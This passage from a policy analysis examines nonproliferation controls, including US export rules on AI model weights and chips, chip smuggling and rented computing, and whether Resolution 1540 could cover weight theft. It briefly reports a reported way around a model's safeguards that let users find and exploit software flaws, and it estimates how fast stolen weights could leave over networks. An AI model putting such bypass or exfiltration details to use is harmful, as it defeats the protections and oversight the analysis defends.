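In another case that month, an Iranian citizen pleaded guilty in Seattle to smuggling military technology to Iran, including military sonar parts bought from a Washington state business (KIRO 7, *Iranian national pleads guilty in Seattle to smuggling military technology to Iran*, 2026). Like most prosecutions, this one punished a supplier after the technology had left the country.

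The United States has also used force to stop cargo at sea. Faucon and Seligman (2025), in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*, describe a November 2025 raid in the Indian Ocean in which American special forces seized dual-use goods bound for companies that buy for Iran's missile programme. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) mentions spectrometers and gyroscopes among the goods. The shipment had already left China, so any export controls there had either not applied or not worked. The raid stopped it, and the cargo was destroyed, so it could not reach another buyer.

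The seizure of the Iranian container ship Touska in April 2026 is weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that a destroyer blew a hole in the ship's engine room and American forces then stopped it for trying to get past a naval blockade of Iranian ports. *Seized Iranian ship likely carrying equipment deemed dual use* (Saul, 2026) cites maritime security sources who thought it probably carried dual-use goods. Even if they were right, a blockade stops ships whatever they carry, and few governments could or would use one to enforce export controls.

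The United States continues to find new suppliers to sanction. In May 2026 it listed 11 more entities and three people in Iran, China, Belarus and the United Arab Emirates, according to Iran Watch's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026). As with interdictions, a longer list could mean better detection or more trade. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China-Iran Fact Sheet* (2026) does show that the trade has been substantial, since investigators have found Chinese sensors, voltage converters and semiconductors in Iranian drones.

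These controls did not stop North Korea's largest known nuclear export, its help in building a reactor in Syria. Israel bombed the reactor in 2007, before it was finished. In two of the five PSI successes that American officials described in 2008, governments had stopped missile-related equipment for Syria. Both took place in 2007, when the reactor was at least well under way and perhaps nearly complete.

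### Does the absence of a second Khan show that controls worked?

Salisbury observes that the two decades after 2003 produced no proliferation network quite like Khan's. This is weak evidence that export controls and interdiction worked, because such networks may be rare anyway. Khan's, which GAO describes as the first private nuclear network run for profit, came to light 35 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. If networks of this kind came to light at random about once every 35 years, the chance of finding none in the following 23 years would be slightly over 50 per cent, even if nothing had changed. One case is far too few to establish a real rate, so this calculation is only an illustration.

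A second network might also exist undetected. American intelligence had only partly penetrated Khan's network by 2000, 13 years after its first major sale. A network that started in the mid-2010s could still be unknown if it were equally well hidden. The Liu and Ghomi allegations support this possibility, since both describe schemes that lasted more than a decade. However, intelligence agencies now know what an order as large as Libya's looks like, though a seller of designs alone would be much harder to notice.

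There may also be fewer customers. Libya gave up its programme. Iran and North Korea have built thousands of centrifuges and would gain less from a complete plant than they did from Khan's first samples. Salisbury adds that more information about the technology is now public and that more manufacturers can make the parts, so a determined state may not need a supplier like Khan. In that case, his successors would have lost business even if export controls had not improved.

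State suppliers may also have replaced private ones. A government supplied the Syrian reactor, and Salisbury thinks North Korea's leadership would probably approve any future sales from that country. Resolution 1540 would do little to restrain a government that chooses to sell, although sanctions and interdiction could still stop the cargo.

Intelligence work is harder to separate from the controls because the two usually work together. The BBC China stop depended on informants, and the European government refused the licence for the Iranian coolers after a tip from abroad. But without a licensing law, it might have had no way to act on that tip. If officials published how each case began, outsiders could see how often licensing staff and customs officers found suspicious orders by themselves. A high share would be good evidence that the controls work without help from intelligence agencies.

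The controls have almost certainly made buying harder. Iranian buyers would not need false export filings and chains of front companies if they could order openly. Wolf made this modest claim for the PSI in 2005, saying it "raises the price" of proliferation. The public cases rarely show how much extra the buyers paid, how long they waited or what they failed to get, so the size of the effect is hard to measure.

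The buyers' own records would be the best source. They would show which orders suppliers refused, which cargoes disappeared on the way, and whether the buyer then found a substitute. They could also show that would-be customers looked for another supplier like Khan and failed to find one, which would be much stronger evidence than the lack of reported cases since 2003. Of the three countries that bought from Khan, only Libya has renounced its programme and let inspectors reconstruct its purchases in such detail.

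## How export law treats AI model weights and chips

Libya's centrifuge order came to about a million parts, and governments had several chances to find some of them in a port or on a ship. An AI model's weights are just files, which can leave a company over a network connection or on a portable drive.

### How weights spread

An outsider may steal weights by breaking into the developer's systems. An employee or business partner with legitimate access may pass them on without permission. A foreign data centre that holds them under licence may let someone else copy them. In each case somebody breaks a law or a promise to the owner, much as Khan's suppliers did when they used false end-user certificates.

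In an open release, the developer lawfully publishes the weights for anyone to download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall a model once it is released, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. They also find that open models are rapidly catching up with closed ones. If an open model is good enough for a buyer's purpose, the buyer doesn't need a thief or a broker to obtain a closed one.

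The clearest public leaks of model weights came through outsiders whom the developers had given access. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. Neither leak seems to have involved a sale or a foreign government.

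In the best-known insider case, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential files while working with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, but did not include model weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an outside hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

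Public examples of diversion from a licensed data centre are hard to find. Diversion may be rare, or operators may have no reason to report it. Developers also have reasons not to disclose thefts, so the few public cases are a poor guide to how often weights leak.

A rival can copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the American developer Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities this way. Tech Policy Press reported that by August 2026 some American officials were suggesting export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation.

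### The 2025 control on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which included the first American control aimed specifically at weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry covered the weights of any closed model (one whose weights the developer has not published) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform that many.

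BIS used the number of computing operations in training as a proxy for a model's performance, much as the nuclear lists use an alloy's strength to identify metal suitable for centrifuges. An inspector can test a metal tube, but would need the developer's records to check a model's operation count. For an ordinary language model, that count is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of words and word fragments processed in training, and an expert could get only the number of weights from the model file. The threshold would also have missed a later model that reached the same performance with less computing.

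The rule required a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, with large exceptions. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export them without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. Its security conditions for weights stored in other countries were probably the part most relevant to theft.

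The American rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best published ones. This made sense, because requiring a licence achieves little if the buyer can download something better. But a foreign developer could then reduce the number of models the rule covered by publishing a strong one.

The control never applied in practice. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later because the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it, though many accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, treat the announcement as the end of the rule. BIS removed most of the rule, including the entry for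 weights, on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

While that control sat unenforced, the Commerce Department used another power against two particular models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration has not published the framework behind it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. The system dates from June 2026:

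- 2 June: an executive order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government their most advanced models before release.
- 12 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick writes to Anthropic that it needs a licence to give any foreign person access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disables both models for all users.
- 23 June: Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sues to overturn the order.
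- 26 June: a second letter exempts certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.
- 30 June: a third letter withdraws the licence requirement for both models, and access starts to return the next day.

The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic cut them off too because it could not tell at short notice which of its users were foreign. The reason for the order is less clear. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned senior officials of a way around the models' safeguards that let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks,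 according to S&P Global (2026).

The June letter was an "is informed" notice, the kind of private warning that BIS had long used to tell exporters about suspicious customers. The text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was based on grounds other than weapons of mass destruction. Before it was public, Just Security had correctly guessed the type of notice but linked the power to issue it to such weapons. Just Security also noted that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

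One was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require licences for all foreigners.

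### Whether using a model counts as an export

The larger legal difficulty is that Anthropic had not sent its models anywhere. Someone who uses Claude sends text to the company's computers and gets text back, without receiving the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software was not an export if the provider did not hand over technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Its sponsors presumably thought BIS lacked that power.

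Commerce could reply that distillation makes access nearly as good as possession. Harvard Law Review finds this weak because showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though a programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it. It would be odd to apply a stricter test to a chatbot's answers, from which nobody can recover the weights themselves.

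The lawyer Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that some answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. That could justify requiring a licence for answers about centrifuge rotors, for example. This argument fits the June letter less well, because the letter covered the two models as a whole and did not specify any controlled items they might help produce.

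The government seems to have a better legal basis for controlling transfers of model weights than for what it did in June. Harvard Law Review concludes that giving a foreign person access to weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself".

Kessler told the committee that "is informed" letters do not need the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments usually give licence applications. Without that review, BIS can act quickly, which would matter if a developer were about to send weights to a dangerous customer, but a few officials can also shut down a product in secret. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's broader criticism that the government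 has enormous power over frontier models and no coherent rules for when to use it.

The letter continued to influence developers after the restriction ended. According to S&P Global, Kessler said developers now understand that BIS can restrict their models if they skip the voluntary procedure. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Kessler's remark strongly supports that description.

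These controls would have little effect on someone who stole the weights. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. A thief would not apply for a licence, and BIS could not have disabled the stolen copy.

### What applies to weights now

With the list entry gone, unpublished weights are in much the same position as SCOPE's aluminium. They probably still count as technology under the export rules, so a developer may need a licence because of who will receive them or how they will be used. But there is no published threshold that a developer can use to check in advance which models are sensitive.

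| Transfer | Position under American export rules since November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes its weights | Outside the rules, because the information is public |
| A developer copies unpublished weights to a data centre in an allied country | Probably no licence needed, unless BIS has sent the developer a notice |
| A developer sends unpublished weights to a buyer it knows works for Chinese military intelligence | Licence needed |
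| A foreign engineer in California works directly with the weights | Probably a deemed export, but seldom one that needs a licence |
| A customer abroad sends questions to a hosted model | Disputed, because BIS's older opinions and the June 2026 letter conflict |

BIS could write a new entry in the control list. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category for technologies BIS has not yet classified. That would at least let all developers see the same threshold. A licensing rule for weights might also face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system.

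Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at certain chokepoints, even for published weights. The most obvious candidate is the hardware needed to run the models.

### How many chips cross the border illegally

Chips, unlike weights, have to be physically shipped. A stolen model is useless without them, though a thief would not need many. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the model. Two ordinary servers, with eight chips each, would be enough. Export controls can hardly keep two servers out of a country, but serving millions of users or training a successor takes many thousands of chips.

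Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so they inferred the number from press reports and other public evidence. Their estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, which makes 140,000 a rough guess. Even 10,000 chips would be enough to run hundreds of copies of a large model.

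A later press figure is at least compatible with that estimate. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, that would be about 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or roughly 70,000 to 130,000 a year if the pace continued. The newspaper also had incomplete information about the market, and one unusual quarter may be a poor basis for an annual rate.

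Prosecutors' figures are smaller and better documented. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in which smugglers had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, perhaps about 5,000 of them. The estimated total is far larger than this one large case, which could mean that most smuggling goes unpunished or that the estimate is too high.

Legal sales also complicate the count. A January 2026 rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allowed BIS to review licence applications for some advanced chips bound for China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A Chinese buyer who can get these chips under licence has less reason to smuggle them, but still has good reason to smuggle more powerful ones.

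BIS has asked to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global reports. But as of July 2026 it had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, a gap that CSIS, a Washington research institute, calls the longest since 2008.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

A Chinese company may not need to bring chips into China, because it can rent computing time at a data centre in Malaysia or elsewhere. BIS tried to close this route with the November 2026 rule that also removed the entry for weights. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal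 involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS set the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer cannot stay below the threshold by using several sites.

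The threshold makes sense if the main worry is Chinese companies training large models. It is far too high to stop somebody from running stolen weights, because 760 chips could hold nearly 60 copies of the trillion-weight model.

The new rule is easier to defend legally than the June letter because BIS requires the licence for moving the chips, and so does not have to argue that renting them out is itself an export. A data centre that bought chips for local customers may also need a licence to move them later to a site that will mainly serve a Chinese firm. Data centres that already served such firms have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable.

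In the same rule, BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them. Singapore and Malaysia already had some of the region's more developed transit controls, so BIS evidently did not consider an export control law enough to prevent diversion.

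### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia had already tried to address such worries. In July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a strategic trade permit. The rule took effect immediately under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, a catch-all for unlisted goods. The ministry said it was considering whether to add the chips to the control list.

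Basing the duty on section 12 leaves some doubt about how far it goes. That section applies only if the trader knows or suspects that an item will serve a restricted activity, which in this act means work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. A server bound for a commercial AI company in China does not obviously meet that test, yet in its announcement the ministry treats the chips themselves as sensitive, whoever the buyer is. Adding the chips to the control list would have removed the doubt, because listed items need a permit whatever their use.

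The rule also depends on someone declaring the chips. A trader who describes a server as ordinary computer equipment avoids the permit requirement, just as Tahir avoided questions about centrifuge parts.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require export-controlled AI chips to have some means of verifying their location, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and House members introduced a companion version the same month. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025, and the changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the November 2026 rule do not include location checks.

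The usual proposal for checking a chip's location is to have a server at a known place send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area, though probably not to a single building.

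Someone could still disconnect the chip from the internet, but a chip that stopped responding would be a warning sign, and BIS could ask the buyer to produce it. At present, to check whether 1,000 chips are still in a Malaysian data centre, an official has to send someone to look.

Nvidia has objected to building tracking devices or remote off switches into its hardware, arguing that hackers could exploit them. It also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American company. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had nevertheless developed location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers would not install it, so a voluntary version mostly helps honest data centres prove that their chips have not moved. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, which could sit in the Malaysian data centre named on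 its licence while a company in China uses it full time.

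## Which parts of Resolution 1540 and the PSI could apply to model weights

Most controls on nuclear trade give officials some time to act. Singapore asks for a permit application at least five working days before loading, and the BBC China was at sea long enough for Western officials to contact its owner and have it diverted. A thief could move a model file much faster, which would leave officials less time to stop it.

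The one-terabyte model described earlier has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, or 8 trillion bits in total. A link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would send the file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The Marshall Islands has four hours to answer an American request to board a ship, so the whole file could arrive before that deadline.

| Speed of the outgoing link | Time to send one terabyte |
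|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months |

A developer can slow a thief down by limiting how much data leaves its servers. Sending text to 10,000 customers at 50 words a second each takes only 24 megabits per second in total, at about six bytes a word. If the developer capped a group of servers at that rate and a thief used a tenth of it unnoticed, the theft would take more than five weeks. The cap would need exceptions, because some models also produce images and engineers have to copy weights between data centres. It also wouldn't stop an insider from copying the weights to a portable drive.

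The thief then needs thirteen 80-gigabyte chips to hold the file, or seven in a single server if the thief shrinks each parameter to half a byte, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Export controls can hardly stop a purchase that small, but a group would have to buy or rent thousands of chips to run thousands of copies or train a successor. Governments therefore have a better chance of intervening before the file leaves, or when somebody gathers a lot of hardware, than during the few hours in between.

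### Criminal law

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw private work on weapons of mass destruction. A similar ban for model weights would need evidence, an offence that courts can define, and a suspect the police can reach.

Theft of model weights is easier to define than the danger a model poses. A law could forbid taking unpublished weights without the developer's permission, or knowingly receiving stolen weights, and prosecutors would not have to prove what the model could do. But such a law would also protect trivial models, such as a company's customer service chatbot, which the Security Council has no obvious reason to guard. The Council could exclude them by setting a minimum amount of training compute, such as the 10^26 operations in the American rule that never took effect.

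Investigators who find the stolen file should be able to identify it. An exact copy has the same digital fingerprint as the original, and even after some further training, most of the weights would probably be close enough to the original values for an expert to see the connection. The evidence is much weaker if the thief keeps the file hidden and sells only the model's answers.

The main difficulty is reaching the suspect. Many countries already punish hacking and the theft of trade secrets. The UN Convention on Cybercrime, which, as Stimson notes, opened for signature in 2025, requires its parties to criminalise unauthorised access to computers. It binds only the countries that join, but a Council resolution could bind the rest. A thief could then no longer choose a country without such a law, but the government of the chosen country would still have to be willing to arrest the thief.

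Neither instrument would do much about a government's own hackers. Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. Intelligence services are probably the most capable thieves of weights, and the Council's permanent members are unlikely to outlaw such theft because they all have these services.

### Accounting for copies and securing them

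Paragraph 3 of the resolution requires states to account for sensitive items and secure them. Nuclear inspectors check that the opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments, matches what is on the site. A shortfall suggests that material is missing. This works because stolen uranium is no longer on the site, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so a stock check would not reveal the theft.

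A developer would have to keep track of copies and of who opens them. A company that runs a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 chips, with 16 chips to a copy, has about 6,000 legitimate copies loaded at once. Software can record each time a server loads the weights and who approved it, and an auditor can compare that record with the machines. Someone independent should hold a duplicate of the record, because an insider with enough access could delete the original, much as Tinner erased drawings from the factory's computer at SCOPE and later took the hard disk.

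Securing the file is more promising. Relatively few companies develop the most capable closed models, so there are far fewer places to protect than routes out of them. A developer can encrypt stored weights, let only a few people decrypt them, require two people to approve any transfer and cap outgoing traffic. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, objects that nobody can physically secure AI models as they would fissile material, because people can copy or leak them worldwide at minimal cost. That is true once a model has been stolen or leaked, but until then the file sits on servers in guarded buildings, with a limited number of ways out.

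Resolution 1540 requires only "appropriate effective" measures, and if a rule on weights were equally vague, each developer could decide for itself what was enough. Britain plans more specific rules for data centres in general. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring them under the cyber security rules for essential services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A thief with a gigabit link could send the file ten times in that period, so prompt reports would do more to help police trace the thieves and to warn other developers than to prevent the loss.

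### Catch-all licences

A catch-all rule works only if the exporter is willing to apply for a licence or the government knows enough to warn it. Either can happen when a developer sends weights abroad lawfully, for example to a foreign data centre or a research partner. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models both began with people the developer had given access to, so closer checks on recipients would have been worthwhile.

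The rule suits weights better than it suited aluminium in one respect. A developer knows which model it is sending and has usually tested what it can do, whereas SCOPE's supplier probably could not tell that its tubes would become centrifuge casings.

The customer's purpose is harder to judge, because the same general-purpose model can draft letters and search for flaws in software. A customer who sincerely wants it for drafting letters may later use it to search for flaws. Officials would probably do better to ask who will hold the file and how well they will protect it, because officials can check this before and after the transfer.

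As with the June 2026 order to Anthropic, none of this would restrain a thief.

### Transshipment checks and interdiction

A file of model weights has no shipping papers and need not stop anywhere for long, so officers could not hold it the way they can hold a container at a port. Network equipment would break a one-terabyte file into about 670 million packets of 1,500 bytes, a common size, and the packets may take different routes. If the sender has encrypted the file, the operators along the way cannot read it. The volume would not necessarily look suspicious either, since 140 hours of ultra-high-definition video, at 7 gigabytes an hour, is about as large.

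Chips pass through ports, so customs officers can check them much as they check other goods. Smugglers can also evade these checks in the same ways, including through false declarations and front companies.

A data centre that rents out computing power is perhaps the closest equivalent to a free zone like Dubai's. Its operator can find out who a customer is, who owns it and how many chips it is using. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends supplementing chip controls with checks of this kind on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, limits on the computing power available for training, and control over which queries people can run on a model and at what scale. It argues that chip controls alone will fail, partly because of smuggling and partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with less hardware. An adversary would find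 it much harder to get around all three additions than one or two.

Chatham House also warns that separate national rules leave gaps between them. It compares chip smuggling through third countries with the trade in commercial spyware, which brokers and resellers have reportedly helped to grow despite regional export controls. This is a discouraging precedent for weights, which are more like spyware than centrifuges because a seller can copy them and send them electronically.

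Interdiction needs a cargo in a known place, enough time to reach it, and a government that can authorise the search. The seizure also has to deprive the buyer of the goods. When the authorities unloaded the BBC China's containers at Taranto, Libya lost the parts inside. If officials cut off a transfer of model weights when it is 90 per cent complete, the thief can try again as long as they still have access to the developer's system. Interdiction might still work against a courier carrying the weights on a portable drive, or against a shipment of servers, if someone tips off the authorities.

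The PSI's network of contacts would probably be more useful than its ships. A thief may send a file through rented servers in a third country, where it could sit for hours or weeks. Governments could agree in advance how quickly each must order a hosting company to freeze such a server. The UN Convention on Cybercrime already provides for contact points available around the clock, and the Marshall Islands agreement shows how a deadline can keep a slow reply from blocking a search.

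For a server, the deadline would need to be minutes instead of four hours. Many governments would hesitate to let a foreign request take effect that quickly without a judge's approval. Even after a successful freeze, nobody could be sure the thief had not made another copy.

### Assistance

Assistance requires countries that want help and donors with the right skills. Most countries have no leading AI developer, so they would not need to learn how to protect a developer's model weights. Countries that host large data centres or handle many chips, such as Malaysia, would benefit most.

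Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The offer covers model safety but does not mention protecting weights from theft. Most people who know how to protect weights work for developers, cloud companies and intelligence agencies, and they may not want to describe their defences to many foreign officials. The 1540 Committee has also had trouble matching general offers of help with specific requests, and a similar scheme for weights could easily have the same problem.

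### The case for a universal duty

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes extending Resolution 1540 to cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for carrying out the new provisions. Punzi accepts that the resolution already covers some AI systems, such as an autonomous system specially designed to deliver a nuclear weapon, which would count as a means of delivery. But Punzi thinks it seems to exclude dual-use technology, because its provisions refer specifically to weapons purposes.

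That reading seems too narrow. The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology that "could be used" for these weapons, as long as it appears in a treaty, a suppliers' arrangement or a national control list. So a government could arguably bring weights under paragraph 3 by listing them, at least for models that could help someone make such a weapon. US regulations had an entry for weights from January 2025 to November 2026. However, the resolution does not specify whose national list counts, so it is doubtful that one country's entry would create duties for others.

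Punzi also suggests that generative AI could become a weapon of mass destruction, partly because people can use it to spread disinformation. The Council would struggle to agree on an extension that broad, since it would have to decide which political material was dangerous. The risk that a model helps someone build a weapon fits the resolution better. Punzi cites OpenAI's assessment of late 2023, which rated that risk as low, but models have improved so much since then that the rating is of little use.

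Nicolini proposes either amending Resolution 1540 or having the UN adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies. Nicolini is mainly concerned with AI-enabled weapons, such as the autonomous drones reported in Libya, and sets aside the help that AI could give to nuclear, chemical or biological programmes. A duty to guard model weights would go beyond both proposals, but three features of Resolution 1540 make it an attractive template for such a duty.

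Resolution 1540 applies to every state. The Khan network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which had no export controls at the time. Such a gap matters more for weights, because a thief can use any country with a data centre and a good internet connection, whereas Khan's associates needed a precision engineering factory.

States also enforce the resolution themselves, without international inspectors. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let foreigners inspect their leading developers' files. Under a rule like Resolution 1540, each would pass its own laws and police its own companies. The lack of inspectors weakens the resolution against nuclear smuggling, but it would make a similar rule on weights easier to accept.

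Finally, rival powers share an interest in keeping dangerous technology from private groups. The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI, but neither would gain if criminals obtained a model that could find unknown flaws in the software of banks and power grids. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and all five permanent members voted for Resolution 1540.

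This shared interest is weaker when the private group is useful to one side. A government may tolerate hackers who steal from its rival, especially if they pass on what they take. As with Khan, other countries would then struggle to establish whether the thieves had official approval.

### Objections and replies

When the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, it could refer to three weapons treaties and the lists kept by existing suppliers' groups, but no treaty or agreed list defines a dangerous AI model. Talks on autonomous weapons suggest that agreement could take a long time. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that governments were still arguing in 2025, after more than ten years of discussion, over whether the definition of these weapons should include the word "lethal". They add that many other talks on AI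 and security have not got much further than terminology and lists of concerns.

Supporters can reply that in 2004 the Council also left the details of control lists to each state, but differences between national lists helped smugglers. An offence based on theft would largely avoid this problem, while a licensing rule would still need a threshold that many governments could accept.

Lawfully published models weaken the case further. Chatham House points out that American chip controls did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive open models. If open models catch up with closed ones within months, protecting a closed model delays a would-be user only by those months. The delay can still be valuable if, for example, the model is good at finding software flaws, because defenders can use the time to find and repair them first. It is less clear what defenders would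 do with a few months' warning of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Özcan and colleagues want developers to release advanced models openly where the risks are manageable, and governments to invest in institutions that can monitor and respond to misuse. This is a reasonable compromise within one country. Internationally, it works only if developers everywhere hold back models whose risks are not manageable, because a single company could publish an equivalent. Governments may find it harder to agree on restricting open release than on preventing theft because open release, unlike theft, has many legitimate users.

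Because nobody can recall a leaked model, security has to be very good at every developer. Suppose that ten developers each had a 2 per cent chance of losing their weights in any year. The chance that none of them would do so over five years would be about 36 per cent. Halving the annual risk would raise that chance to about 61 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since there is no good estimate of the real risk.

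Nuclear designs are as hard to take back as model weights once they have been copied, and governments still thought it worth controlling the rest of the nuclear trade. But Libya had a bomb design and thousands of centrifuge parts and still could not build a weapon, while someone with stolen weights mainly needs chips, some engineering skill and freely available software. A stolen model does lose its value much faster than a bomb design. Khan's network could sell a 1960s warhead design some forty years later, but a two-year-old model may be worse than one that anyone can download.

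Russia is the main political obstacle in the Council, because it opposes any wider mandate for the 1540 Committee. Evstigneeva did not mention AI when she set out that position in 2025, but Russia also objected that year to bringing digital development into the Committee's work. Supporters of a new duty could propose a separate resolution that gave the Committee no role. That would address Russia's objection to a wider mandate, but Russia could still veto the resolution, and the proposal would revive the old dispute over whether the Council may legislate.

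Developing countries repeatedly said at the Council's September 2025 debate on AI that they feared being left behind, Stimson reports. Licences controlled by a few rich countries could put them further behind. Pakistan and others have made a similar complaint about the nuclear suppliers' lists. A rule limited to theft would be fairer to developing countries, because it would not restrict any model they could lawfully obtain.

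### What governments discussed in 2026

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The leaders also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of the technology (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

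The incident channel could conceivably help after a theft, for example if an American developer traced its weights to a criminal group's server in China. But the American government would have to admit the loss to its main rival, and both sides would have to agree that a theft counts as an incident.

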